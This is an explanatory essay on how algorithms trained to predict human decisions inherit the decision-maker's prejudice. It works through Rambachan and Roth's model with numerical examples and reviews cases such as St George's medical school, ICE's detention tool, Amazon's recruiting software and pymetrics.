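# How algorithms trained to predict human decisions inherit the decision-maker's discrimination

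## What does it mean to train an algorithm on a human decision?

Employers, lenders, courts and police forces use statistical models to score people, for instance on how likely an applicant is to do a job well or how likely a pedestrian is to be carrying a weapon. Developers build these models from records of past cases. Sometimes the records include how each case turned out. Often they include only what somebody decided, such as which applicants a recruiter invited to interview, and the developer trains the model to predict that decision instead. The model then gives high scores to the people the recruiter would probably have invited. If the recruiter held women or Black applicants to a harder standard, that standard is part of the pattern the model learns. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes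 how St George's, a British medical school, used a program in the 1980s that was based on its earlier admission files. The staff who made those earlier decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program's selections had the same bias.

Legal scholars use the slogan "bias in, bias out" for the worry that algorithms inherit discrimination from their training data. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the slogan is true for some ways of training a model and false for others. Much depends on which column of the data the developer trains the model to predict.

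### Scores as averages

Nearly all such models rely on supervised learning. The developer gathers past cases, each with some recorded features (age, time of day, years of experience) and a label, which the model has to predict. A learning algorithm looks for a formula that turns the features into a prediction close to the label. Under the usual measure of closeness, squared error, the best prediction for any combination of features is the average label among the cases that share it. If 100 past cases have the same features, and 20 of them have label 1 and 80 have label 0, a prediction of g produces a total squared error of 20(1 − g)² + 80g², which is smallest at g = 0.2, the share of cases with label 1.

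*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, compares the ideal score to a "statistical lookup table" in which each row shows how often the label was 1 for people with a particular set of features. Real data never fill every row, so learning algorithms approximate the table. The user then picks a cutoff and acts on everyone whose score is above it.

The score for a label Y and recorded features X is E[Y | X = x], the average of Y among people whose features are x. If a developer replaces Y with a different label, the same procedure returns the average of that label, and nothing in the output shows that the meaning has changed. An error in the label therefore does more damage than an error elsewhere in the data. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, a biased definition of the target is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative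 to what the developer meant to predict, while bias in the other columns may not.

### One officer, one recruiter and three labels

Suppose a police officer stops pedestrians and decides whom to search for contraband. Let S = 1 if the officer searches the person and 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. One hundred of the people stopped have the same recorded features: all are men in their twenties who were stopped late in the evening in the same precinct. The officer searches 20 of them and finds contraband on 8.

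A developer could train on the decision label S, using everyone the officer stopped (the full population). The score for such a man is then 0.20, the chance that this officer would search him. With the outcome label Y, only the 20 searched men are usable, because nobody knows what the other 80 were carrying. In this selected sample, the score is 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The third option is the compound label Y·S, which is 1 only if the officer both searched the man and found something. This label counts the 80 unsearched men as carrying nothing, so the score drops to 0.08.

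In the second example, a recruiter replaces the officer, S = 1 means a hire, and Y = 1 means good performance in the job. Of 100 applicants with the same degree and the same years of experience, the recruiter hires 10, and 7 of those do well. The table gives the scores for both examples. Its last row depends on outcomes that nobody could observe, so we assume that 4 of the unsearched men had contraband and that 30 of the rejected applicants would have done well.

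| Label | Sample | Officer | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (S) | Full population | 20/100 = 0.20 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Outcome (Y) | Selected sample | 8/20 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Compound (Y·S) | Full population | 8/100 = 0.08 | 7/100 = 0.07 |
| True rate of Y, never observed | Full population | 12/100 = 0.12 | 37/100 = 0.37 |

None of the three labels recovers the true rate, and their errors differ greatly in size. A developer who reported any of these scores as "risk" or "suitability" would be using the word imprecisely.

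Outcomes are visible only for the people whom a human selected, and this gap in the outcome column is called the selective labels problem. Banks see repayment only from borrowers who got a loan, and colleges see grades only from students they admitted. The problem also makes it difficult to check a finished model. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the model is meant to improve.

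A high score hurts the pedestrian, because a search is a burden, but helps the applicant, because a job is a benefit. A model therefore becomes "more favourable" to a group when its scores for that group fall in policing or rise in hiring.

### The decision rule

All 100 men looked the same on paper, so the officer presumably picked those 20 because of differences visible on the street. The officer saw how each man behaved, and the recruiter heard how each applicant spoke in an interview. Facts that the human sees and uses but that the training data do not contain are called unobservables, U. In the example, they helped the officer predict who had contraband: 40% of the searched men had it, against 5% of the men the officer let go.

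Prejudice enters through the bar that the decision-maker sets. Rambachan and Roth model the officer's motives as a sum of gains and costs. Finding contraband is worth 1 and every search costs c. Searching a member of the disadvantaged group, marked R = 1, brings an additional reward τ that has nothing to do with contraband. A search therefore pays Y + τR − c, and letting the person walk on pays nothing. The officer cannot know Y beforehand and has to rely on the best estimate from everything in view, E[Y | X, U, R]. A search is worthwhile when its expected payoff is zero or more, which gives the rule:

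search (S = 1) if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

With c = 0.30 and τ = 0.10, the officer searches a white pedestrian once the estimated chance of contraband reaches 30%, and a Black pedestrian once it reaches 20%.

In hiring, where selection is a benefit, prejudice raises the bar instead:

hire (S = 1) if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

A hiring model in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin 2022) illustrates where the bar comes from. Suppose a good hire earns the firm 2 and a bad hire loses it 3. If p is the chance of a good hire, the firm breaks even when 2p = 3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6, so c = 0.6. A recruiter who feels an extra loss of 0.5 from hiring someone in the disadvantaged group requires 2p − 3(1 − p) ≥ 0.5. The bar for that group rises to 0.7, so τ is 0.1 on the probability scale. In both formulas, a larger τ means a more prejudiced human.

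Economists call this taste-based discrimination, after Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Rambachan and Roth apply the term to any decision-maker who acts as if the payoff or cost differed by group, whether because of dislike, a real cost or a misperception.

In statistical discrimination, a theory that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow in the 1970s, the decision-maker has no taste for or against a group but uses group membership as a stand-in for something relevant that is hard to see. A recruiter who believes that one group has had worse training on average, and marks down each of its members accordingly, is discriminating statistically. In the rule above, R inside the expectation E[Y | X, U, R] allows for statistical discrimination, while the term τR represents taste. If τ = 0, two people with the same estimated chance face the same bar, but equal treatment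 is not guaranteed because R can still affect the estimate.

This is a fairly narrow picture of prejudice. It fits an officer who consistently applies a lower threshold to Black pedestrians, but is a worse fit for a recruiter who skims some applicants' CVs and so judges them less accurately, or one whose estimates rely on a stereotype. Rambachan and Roth warn that models of discrimination based on stereotypes, or on predictions that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

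### Why developers use decisions as labels

Even when the user cares about an outcome, such as contraband or job performance, developers may train an algorithm on the human decision, mainly because data on decisions are more plentiful. The organisation routinely records a decision for every case, and it is available the same day. Outcomes take longer to observe, and most cases never produce one.

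Employers have far more data on screening decisions than on job performance. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) uses data on 799,000 external applicants to 3,608 job postings. A typical posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got beyond the first interview and 2 received offers. The firm therefore has a screening decision for all 233 applicants but can observe the job performance of at most two. An outside platform may not have even those two outcomes. The same study gives LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool for finding candidates, as an example of a system trained on recruiters' decisions because it lacks data on how the candidates perform.

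Some tasks have no objective outcome to predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the fairness textbook, gives the example of essay grading. There is no fact about an essay's quality to wait for, so developers train on the marks that teachers gave. The chapter also describes how programmers once tried to write experts' reasoning down as explicit rules, and failed partly because people often cannot explain how they decide. Fitting a model to examples that experts have labeled avoids the need for an explanation. The model can also improve on the human decisions by smoothing out some of the inconsistency between graders. More often, though, developers seem to choose a target because they already have data for it, which the chapter calls a "target of convenience". Jin similarly suggests that managers at firms may simply ask engineers to find a target that makes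 selection easier.

How many commercial hiring tools are trained on human decisions is harder to establish than the literature sometimes implies. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls it "common" to predict the recruiter's interview decision. It also calls the compound label "common", in which developers enter a zero for everyone who was not interviewed. The study uses neither, because it reasons that both confuse the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. It trains only on interviewed applicants, which leaves 2,617 usable cases out of the 48,719 people who applied before 2018.

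Rambachan and Roth likewise call the decision label common in hiring, citing among other papers a survey of vendors, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019). The survey is weak support for that claim. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the public websites of 18 companies that sell algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Eight of the companies built their assessments on data about the client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the target. The survey's examples of targets are performance reviews, sales numbers and retention time. These all concern what happened after hiring, although a performance review is itself a manager's judgement and has its own problems.

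The survey does not prove the opposite. Companies do not always publish their targets, and Raghavan and colleagues left out firms that supply only job boards or marketplaces or that otherwise do not assess applicants at the screening stage. Tools that rank profiles for recruiters to contact, such as LinkedIn's, are used earlier in hiring, where outcome data are scarcest. The survey also found that vendors who want to use outcome data have trouble getting it, because many client companies keep no comprehensive performance data and no client has any on the people it turned away.

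Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by the standards of US employment law. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. Disparities like these could arise from copying recruiters, from slanted performance data or from real differences in the recorded features, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which label the algorithms were trained to predict.

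### "Bias in, bias out"

The legal argument dates from the mid-2010s. Barocas and Selbst (2014) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, that flawed data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". In July 2015 they gave a shorter version to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, they imagine an employer who has consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A computer trained on those hiring decisions may learn to reject such women and Black applicants too, because it has to treat those decisions as correct.

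The testimony distinguishes this from a skewed sample, in which discrimination has left few members of a group in the employer's records. In the notation above, the prejudiced recruiter who rejected the graduates corrupts the label S itself, whereas the recruiter in the skewed sample affects which people have a recorded Y. Barocas and Selbst expected harm from both, but the two turn out to behave quite differently.

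Mayson used the slogan as the title of her 2019 article on criminal justice, *Bias In, Bias Out*, adapting it from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Her claim is wider than that of Barocas and Selbst. She argues that prediction reflects the past like a mirror, so if police arrested Black people more often than white people in the data, a model of arrests will predict more arrests of Black people. An unequal history is enough to produce this result, even if no individual is prejudiced. Like Rambachan and Roth after her, she traces the disparity to the target variable.

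Mayson's claim concerns the gap between groups, which could persist even at τ = 0. The narrower claim, that a model takes on the prejudice of the people whose decisions generated its data, can be tested more cleanly. The test is what economists call a comparative static: increase τ while holding the population, the recorded features and the unobservables fixed, and see which way the disadvantaged group's scores move. The result is bias inheritance, as the slogan implies, if the model treats the group worse as τ grows, and bias reversal if it treats the group better.

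## Which real systems have copied human decisions?

The admissions program at St George's is the best-documented case of a computer copying its users' discrimination. It is unusual because a member of staff seems to have done by hand what a learning algorithm would do today.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's in London, assessed applications himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year in the 1970s, and assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of the people they interviewed got an offer, so for most applicants the first screening decided the outcome. Franglen thought a computer could screen applications faster and hoped it would remove inconsistencies between assessors.

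He studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote a program to do the same. According to Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the program was modified repeatedly until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year the computer and the assessors both graded the applicants, and the school's administrators took the close match as proof that the program could replace the panel. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening. Its target was therefore a decision label, the panel's own grading. Neither account mentions any check on how well the chosen students later did.

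The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law, later found that the program deducted points for non-European names. According to IEEE Spectrum, the deduction could be 15 points, and women lost 3 points on average.

A first-hand account fits these weights closely. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986. Joe Collier was a senior lecturer at the school. Inside, an administrator called William Evans was processing applications, and the screen showed questions about sex and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the same applicant twice. As a "male/Caucasian" the applicant scored 19, and as a "female/non Caucasian" 37, where a higher score was worse.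 Evans explained that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. The gap of 18 points equals the two penalties added together. (IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, so the two accounts disagree about the direction of the scale, but not about the size of the penalties.)

Several people at the school had known for years. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans warned a line manager that it discriminated, and the manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. Some staff reviewed the program internally and noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Collier had written four letters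 to the dean about a handwritten number on the application forms and received one reply, which did not address the question. Franglen came in during the demonstration in Evans's office, and when Collier called the program illegal, Franglen answered that it used to be worse.

The next day Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the commission. The commission reported in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. It could have served a formal notice on the school but decided not to. St George's tried to contact the people affected and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Collier's colleagues ostracised him, and he became a professor only several years later.

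According to the 1988 editorial, the programmer analysed how staff chose and then adjusted the rules until the scores matched. Later retellings often imply instead that the program learned from a file of old cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, for example, lists previous admission and rejection decisions among its data inputs. Franglen's remark about earlier admissions data is compatible with either version. None of these accounts mentions a regression or another automatic method of choosing the weights, so the 15 points were most likely set by hand, with the panel's gradings as the guide.

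This difference has fairly little effect on whether a program inherits discrimination. Someone who keeps adjusting a formula until it reproduces a panel's gradings is minimising error against the panel's decisions, as a training algorithm does, only more slowly. The formula will end up with the panel's standards for the same reason. The difference matters more for how easily others could have noticed the discrimination. Franglen's program contained an explicit rule about race that anyone who opened it could read, whereas a modern model might spread the same penalty over hundreds of features that look unrelated to race.

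Lowry and Macpherson insist that the program added no bias and only reproduced that of the school's selectors. Its 90–95% match with the panel is weaker evidence for this than it looks. IEEE Spectrum describes that figure both as a correlation and as how often the program agreed with the panel. If it was the share of matching decisions, a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time, because the panel rejected three-quarters of them. And the 60 people who may have lost an interview each year were 3% of all applicants. The program could have treated them much more harshly or leniently than the panel did and still have agreed with it on over 90% of the forms. We can be confident that the program took on the panel's discrimination, but it may have discriminated more or less than the panel did.

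St George's had a higher share of students with non-European names than many other London medical schools. Collier and Burke counted names among students sitting their final examinations at 11 of the schools from 1982 to 1984, and found 12% at St George's, 5% at Westminster Medical School and 16% at the Royal Free. A British medical degree takes five or six years, so these students had entered before the program replaced the panel, and the 12% is weak evidence about the program. It is also weak evidence about the panel because, as Lowry and Macpherson point out, the share of minority students means little unless we know their share among applicants. A school where 20% of applicants but only 12% of students have non-European names gives more reason to suspect discrimination than one where both figures are 5%.

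### A detention tool adjusted to its users

US immigration officials also adjusted a scoring tool towards the decisions of the people who used it, although they had started with nearly the opposite aim. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. By early 2013, officers had to complete one for almost every adult in the agency's custody, between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year. Evans and Koulish (2020) sued the government to obtain more than 1,700 pages of records, and reconstructed the tool's rules from them in *Manipulating Risk*. The tool adds up points for danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommends detention or release. A supervisor makes the final decision.

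The Obama administration hoped that the tool would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people. Officers could object, but they had to enter a reason. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed these objections in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Officers and supervisors objected more often when the tool rated somebody low-risk than high-risk, so on the whole they wanted more detention. Policy-makers responded by adding, deleting and re-weighting risk factors to reduce the objections. In the abstract of the journal version, Koulish and Calvo (2021) write that this dissent informed more punitive versions of the scoring rules.

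According to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, but 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. Changes to the algorithm can't explain all of the variation, though. Koulish and Calvo found that in the year after the 2012 election, the rate of objections fell from 30% to a little over 15% while the version in use stayed the same. As the 2016 election approached, the rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%. Officers' standards evidently shifted with the political calendar, so officials who tune the tool to match officers' decisions are trying to match standards that change.

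Officials edited the rules to increase the officers' agreement, which made that agreement a target in a loose sense, but none of this is training on a label in the strict sense. Evans and Koulish asked the government for the data behind the choice of factors and weights, and received no document that showed where the tool's logic came from.

This case also differs from St George's because the officers passed on a low bar for detaining anyone at all (c in the decision rule), and the edits moved the tool's bar towards theirs. To find prejudice against a particular group (a positive τ), we would need to compare detainees of different origins who posed the same risk, but Evans and Koulish left the demographics of the people detained to later publications. The edits harmed the people whom ICE would otherwise have released, whatever their background.

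The tool also influenced the officers. Records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union and described by The Intercept (2020) in its coverage of a lawsuit over the tool show that ICE removed the option of bond in 2015. In 2017 the agency removed the option of recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses the suddenness of the second change to estimate its effect, and finds that actual releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. A model trained on ICE's detention decisions now would be trained partly on the earlier tool's output.

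### The British visa "streaming tool"

The British case involves an alleged loop of this kind. For several years the Home Office, which handles immigration, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, said in a statement included in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* that the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities whose applicants automatically received a "red" rating and were likely to be denied a visa.

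Foxglove represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, in a legal challenge to the tool. According to EIN, JCWI's main complaint was that the tool was designed to discriminate by nationality. If so, it could discriminate without learning from past decisions. The campaigners' other complaint was about the data behind the tool, which is closer to copying human decisions. Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) alleges that biased visa and enforcement statistics helped determine which countries stayed on the list.

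A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose officials refuse 10% of applicants from each of two countries, and the Home Office puts one of the countries on the list. Officials then look harder for reasons to refuse its applicants, and the refusal rate rises to 20%. If next year's list depends on refusal rates, the country will stay on it because of decisions that the listing helped to cause, even though its applicants are no different from before.

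It is unclear whether the real tool worked like this, because the Home Office did not disclose what else went into the ratings and withdrew the tool before a court could rule. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) quotes a letter of 3 August 2020 in which government lawyers promised to stop using it "pending a redesign" but denied that it was discriminatory. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined the "interim workflow routing solution" that the Home Office was by then using for visit visas.

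### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting software is probably the most famous example of an algorithm that discriminated in hiring. The original report does not establish that the software copied recruiters' decisions, though writers often cite it as a model that did.

Most public information about Amazon's experimental recruiting tool comes from Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters article based on five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh began building the software in 2014. They made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The software rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down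 graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but other words could still act as proxies. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and some results seemed close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

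It is hard to say whether the tool harmed anyone. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Dastin reports that the models learned from patterns in CVs that people, mostly men, had submitted to Amazon over ten years. Dastin does not specify what label the models had to predict. It could have been which applicants Amazon hired, how well employees performed, or how closely a CV resembled earlier ones.

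The fact that most of the CVs came from men doesn't explain the penalty against women well if the model was trained to predict hiring decisions. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters hire 10% of each. Training on those decisions wouldn't lead a model to mark women down, however few they are. It may predict less accurately for women because it has fewer examples, but that is a different problem. For the model to learn a consistent penalty, recruiters would have to hire women less often than men with otherwise similar CVs. The penalty would therefore suggest prejudiced recruiters if Amazon trained on past hiring decisions, but a mostly male workforce might be enough to produce it if Amazon trained on something else.

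### Models trained on current employees

Bommasani and colleagues documented an example of this alternative in their study of 4 million applications. The vendor was pymetrics, whose applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role (the positive examples) from random profiles in the pymetrics database (the negative examples).

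This label does not fit neatly into any of the three types in the table above. The data leave out rejected applicants, so the model does not directly learn whom the recruiter turned down. The label also does not record good performance, although an employer could choose its best workers as the examples. Current employees are people who applied, were hired and stayed, and a recruiter's prejudice can affect only some of those steps.

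Suppose a client supplies 50 employees, 45 of whom are men, and the vendor adds 50 random profiles, half of them men. The data then contain 70 men, 45 of them employees, and 30 women, 5 of them employees. The average label is 45/70 = 0.64 for men and 5/30 = 0.17 for women. If the features reveal a person's sex, the model will score women much lower, even if the recruiters treated every applicant identically and few women applied. If Amazon's engineers built their tool in a similar way, the male-dominated pool would explain the penalty even if no recruiter was prejudiced.

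Pymetrics did not give its models applicants' race or sex, and it tried to remove disparities from each model. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the 0.8 threshold below which US regulators generally see a sign of adverse impact, if the difference is statistically significant. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. If the models for those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

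Researchers found these disparities only because pymetrics gave them its records from 2018 to 2022, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their work. An individual applicant could hardly have detected the disparities. The study does not trace them to prejudiced recruiters, and doing so would be difficult with this label, because the same gap could come from who applied, who was hired, who stayed, or how different groups play the games.

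The study also shows that 42 of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant to one company could be rejected for not resembling the employees of another.

### Ranking by recruiters' messages

LinkedIn is the clearest case of a job platform training on recruiters' behaviour. Its engineers said in 2018 that its search tool for recruiters was designed to predict whether a recruiter would message a candidate and get a positive reply.

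This is close to a compound label, with the recruiter's message as S and the candidate's reply as Y. If recruiters message women less often than men with the same experience, the women will have fewer positive labels, even if they would have been just as keen to reply. That is a reason to expect LinkedIn's rankings to inherit bias, but it does not show how much they inherited.

### The lawsuits

An American lawsuit may eventually reveal more about what hiring software learns from. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the software company Workday in California in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, and led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 the same judge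 allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

In August 2025 Arshon Harper, who is Black, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan after applying for about 150 jobs at the company. He alleges that its screening software reproduced racial bias in past hiring data by using details such as schools and postcodes as proxies for race.

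Both claims are allegations. The two rulings in the Workday case settled who could be sued and on whose behalf, but did not decide what the company had trained its models to predict. If either case reaches the exchange of technical evidence, the training label will be one of the first things worth asking for.

### How few labels are on record

The public can check what the developer was trying to match in only three of these systems. An official investigation revealed it for St George's, a research agreement for pymetrics, and the engineers' own publications for LinkedIn. Of the three, only St George's was both designed simply to match human decisions and found by an official body to have discriminated. Its program dates from 1979, and its weights were probably set by hand. The argument that models inherit prejudice from decision labels must therefore rest mostly on theory and experiments,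 with the historical record as an illustration.

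## Why does a model that predicts the decision take on the prejudice?

A model trained on the decision label estimates how often the human chose people with a given record. A more prejudiced officer searches every Black pedestrian whom a less prejudiced officer would have searched, plus some others, so the search rate for Black pedestrians with a given record can rise with prejudice but cannot fall. Rambachan and Roth prove this in Theorem 2 of their paper.

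### The proof

Black pedestrians with the same record x look identical in the data, but the officer also sees U and estimates each person's chance of carrying contraband, the assessed probability p = E[Y | X = x, U, R = 1]. Under the decision rule, the officer searches anyone with p ≥ c − τ.

The model's score for these people is the average of S among them. Once we know what the officer saw, nothing about S is uncertain: it is 1 if p reaches the bar and 0 if it does not. The average is therefore the share of people whose assessed probability reaches the bar:

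score = P(p ≥ c − τ | X = x, R = 1).

Now imagine two officers who face the same pedestrians and form the same estimates, but one has prejudice τ₁ and the other a larger prejudice τ₂. The more prejudiced officer has the lower bar. Anyone who reaches the higher bar also reaches the lower one, so the officers disagree only about the people in between:

score(τ₂) − score(τ₁) = P(c − τ₂ ≤ p < c − τ₁ | X = x, R = 1).

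A share of people cannot be negative, so the score never falls as τ rises. It stays the same only if nobody with record x lies between the two bars. For white pedestrians the bar is c whatever τ is, so their scores do not change.

The proof assumes that extra prejudice adds searches and removes none. If prejudice led officers to search some Black pedestrians in place of others, the score for a particular record could fall. The proof also assumes that the officer's assessed probabilities do not change with τ, though they could be badly wrong.

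The training data include the same pedestrians whatever τ is, and prejudice only changes some of their labels from 0 to 1. Rambachan and Roth contrast this with training on the outcome label, where prejudice changes which pedestrians are in the sample and can move the scores in the opposite direction.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the assessed probabilities of people with record x are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and c = 0.3. An unprejudiced officer searches everyone between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a quarter of them, so the model learns a score of 0.25. A prejudice of τ = 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the officer searches half of them and the model learns a score of 0.5.

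A prejudiced recruiter raises the bar for the disadvantaged group from c to c + τ. Suppose c = 0.6 and applicants with a certain record have assessed chances of doing well spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. An unprejudiced recruiter hires three-quarters of them. If τ = 0.1, the bar for the disadvantaged group is 0.7, and the prejudiced recruiter hires only half of that group's applicants with the same record.

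| Prejudice (τ) | Officer's bar | Learned search score | Recruiter's bar | Learned hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0 |

As τ grows, the scores move in opposite directions, but the disadvantaged group does worse in both cases. Members of the other group with the same spread of assessed probabilities keep the scores in the top row.

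The officer's estimates for pedestrians with record x are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and average 0.2, so if they are accurate, one in five of these pedestrians is carrying contraband. At τ = 0.3, the model still gives every Black pedestrian among them a score of 1, which is a perfectly accurate prediction of what this officer would do.

Jin shows that strong enough prejudice reduces the hiring score to 0. In the earlier example, a good hire earned the firm 2 and a bad hire lost it 3. If the recruiter feels an extra loss of 2 from hiring anyone in the disadvantaged group, even a candidate certain to succeed is not worth hiring, so the score is 0. Jin also allows for negative prejudice, where the recruiter favours the group. A felt bonus of 3 would make up for a certain failure, so the recruiter would hire everyone and the score would be 1. A model trained on the recruiter's decisions therefore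 copies favouritism just as it copies prejudice.

### Marginal cases

In the table, each increase of 0.1 in τ raises the search score by 0.25. The slope is therefore 2.5, which is the density of people at the bar. If people with record x are spread evenly over a range 0.4 wide, each slice 0.1 wide contains a quarter of them. For other distributions, if F(p) is the share of these people whose assessed probability is below p, the score is 1 − F(c − τ). When the distribution is smooth, the score's slope in τ is the density f(c − τ). Prejudice therefore has the largest effect on records where many people are close to the bar.

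The same prejudice can change the score a lot for one record and not at all for another. Suppose that men stopped near a certain bar late at night have assessed probabilities spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.35. A prejudice of 0.05 raises their score from 0.5 to 1, because it lowers the officer's search threshold from the middle of that range to the bottom. Now suppose that elderly men stopped at noon have assessed probabilities between 0 and 0.1. The same officer searches none of them, Black or white, unless τ exceeds 0.2, so a check of the model on these men alone would show no sign of a smaller prejudice.

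The model can take on the prejudice even if the officer sees nothing that is missing from the data. Without such unobservables, everyone with the same record and race would have the same assessed probability, and the score would be either 0 or 1. Prejudice would then raise the score from 0 to 1 for a few records and leave the others unchanged. Bias reversal, by contrast, depends on unobservables.

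### Noisy officers

Real officers are less consistent than the decision rule implies. A tired or distracted officer may search one person and let an identical person go an hour later. Rambachan and Roth's Proposition 2 covers this by adding a random error ε to the assessment, so that the officer searches if p + ε ≥ c − τ. The earlier proof still works with p + ε in place of p, because lowering the threshold still adds people to the group searched without removing anyone.

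Suppose the error in the policing example is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. The four scores are then 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875. Only the last differs from the score without errors, because some low-risk people now fall below even the lowest bar. The result depends on the errors having the same distribution at every level of prejudice. If more prejudiced officers are also more erratic, raising τ also changes the distribution of errors, and Proposition 2 does not cover the combined effect.

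### Cutoffs and limited places

Suppose a police department searches everyone whose score is at least 0.6. In the first example, the score for Black pedestrians with record x reaches 0.6 when τ is 0.14. If τ is lower, the department searches nobody with this record, despite the difference in scores. If τ is higher, it searches every Black pedestrian with the record and no white ones. A cutoff can hide or magnify the effect of the officer's prejudice, but it cannot reverse it. Rambachan and Roth's Corollary 2 shows that if the automated rule searches a Black pedestrian at one level of τ, it would also search that person at any higher level.

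Employers more often have a fixed number of interviews to give. The scores stay the same, but prejudice against one group now also affects the other group's chances of an interview. Suppose an employer can interview 100 of 200 applicants. Fifty Black and 50 white applicants have the strong record from the hiring example, with assessed chances from 0.5 to 0.9. Another 50 of each have a weaker record, with assessed chances from 0.4 to 0.8. A model trained on an unprejudiced recruiter's decisions scores the strong record at 0.75 and the weaker one at 0.5, so all 100 interviews go to applicants with the strong record.

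If the recruiter has τ = 0.2, the score for Black applicants with the strong record falls to 0.25. White applicants with the weaker record still score 0.5 and now rank above them. All 100 interviews go to white applicants, half of whom gain a place although their scores have not changed. With a fixed cutoff of 0.6, those 50 would not have been interviewed, and the employer would have interviewed fewer people.

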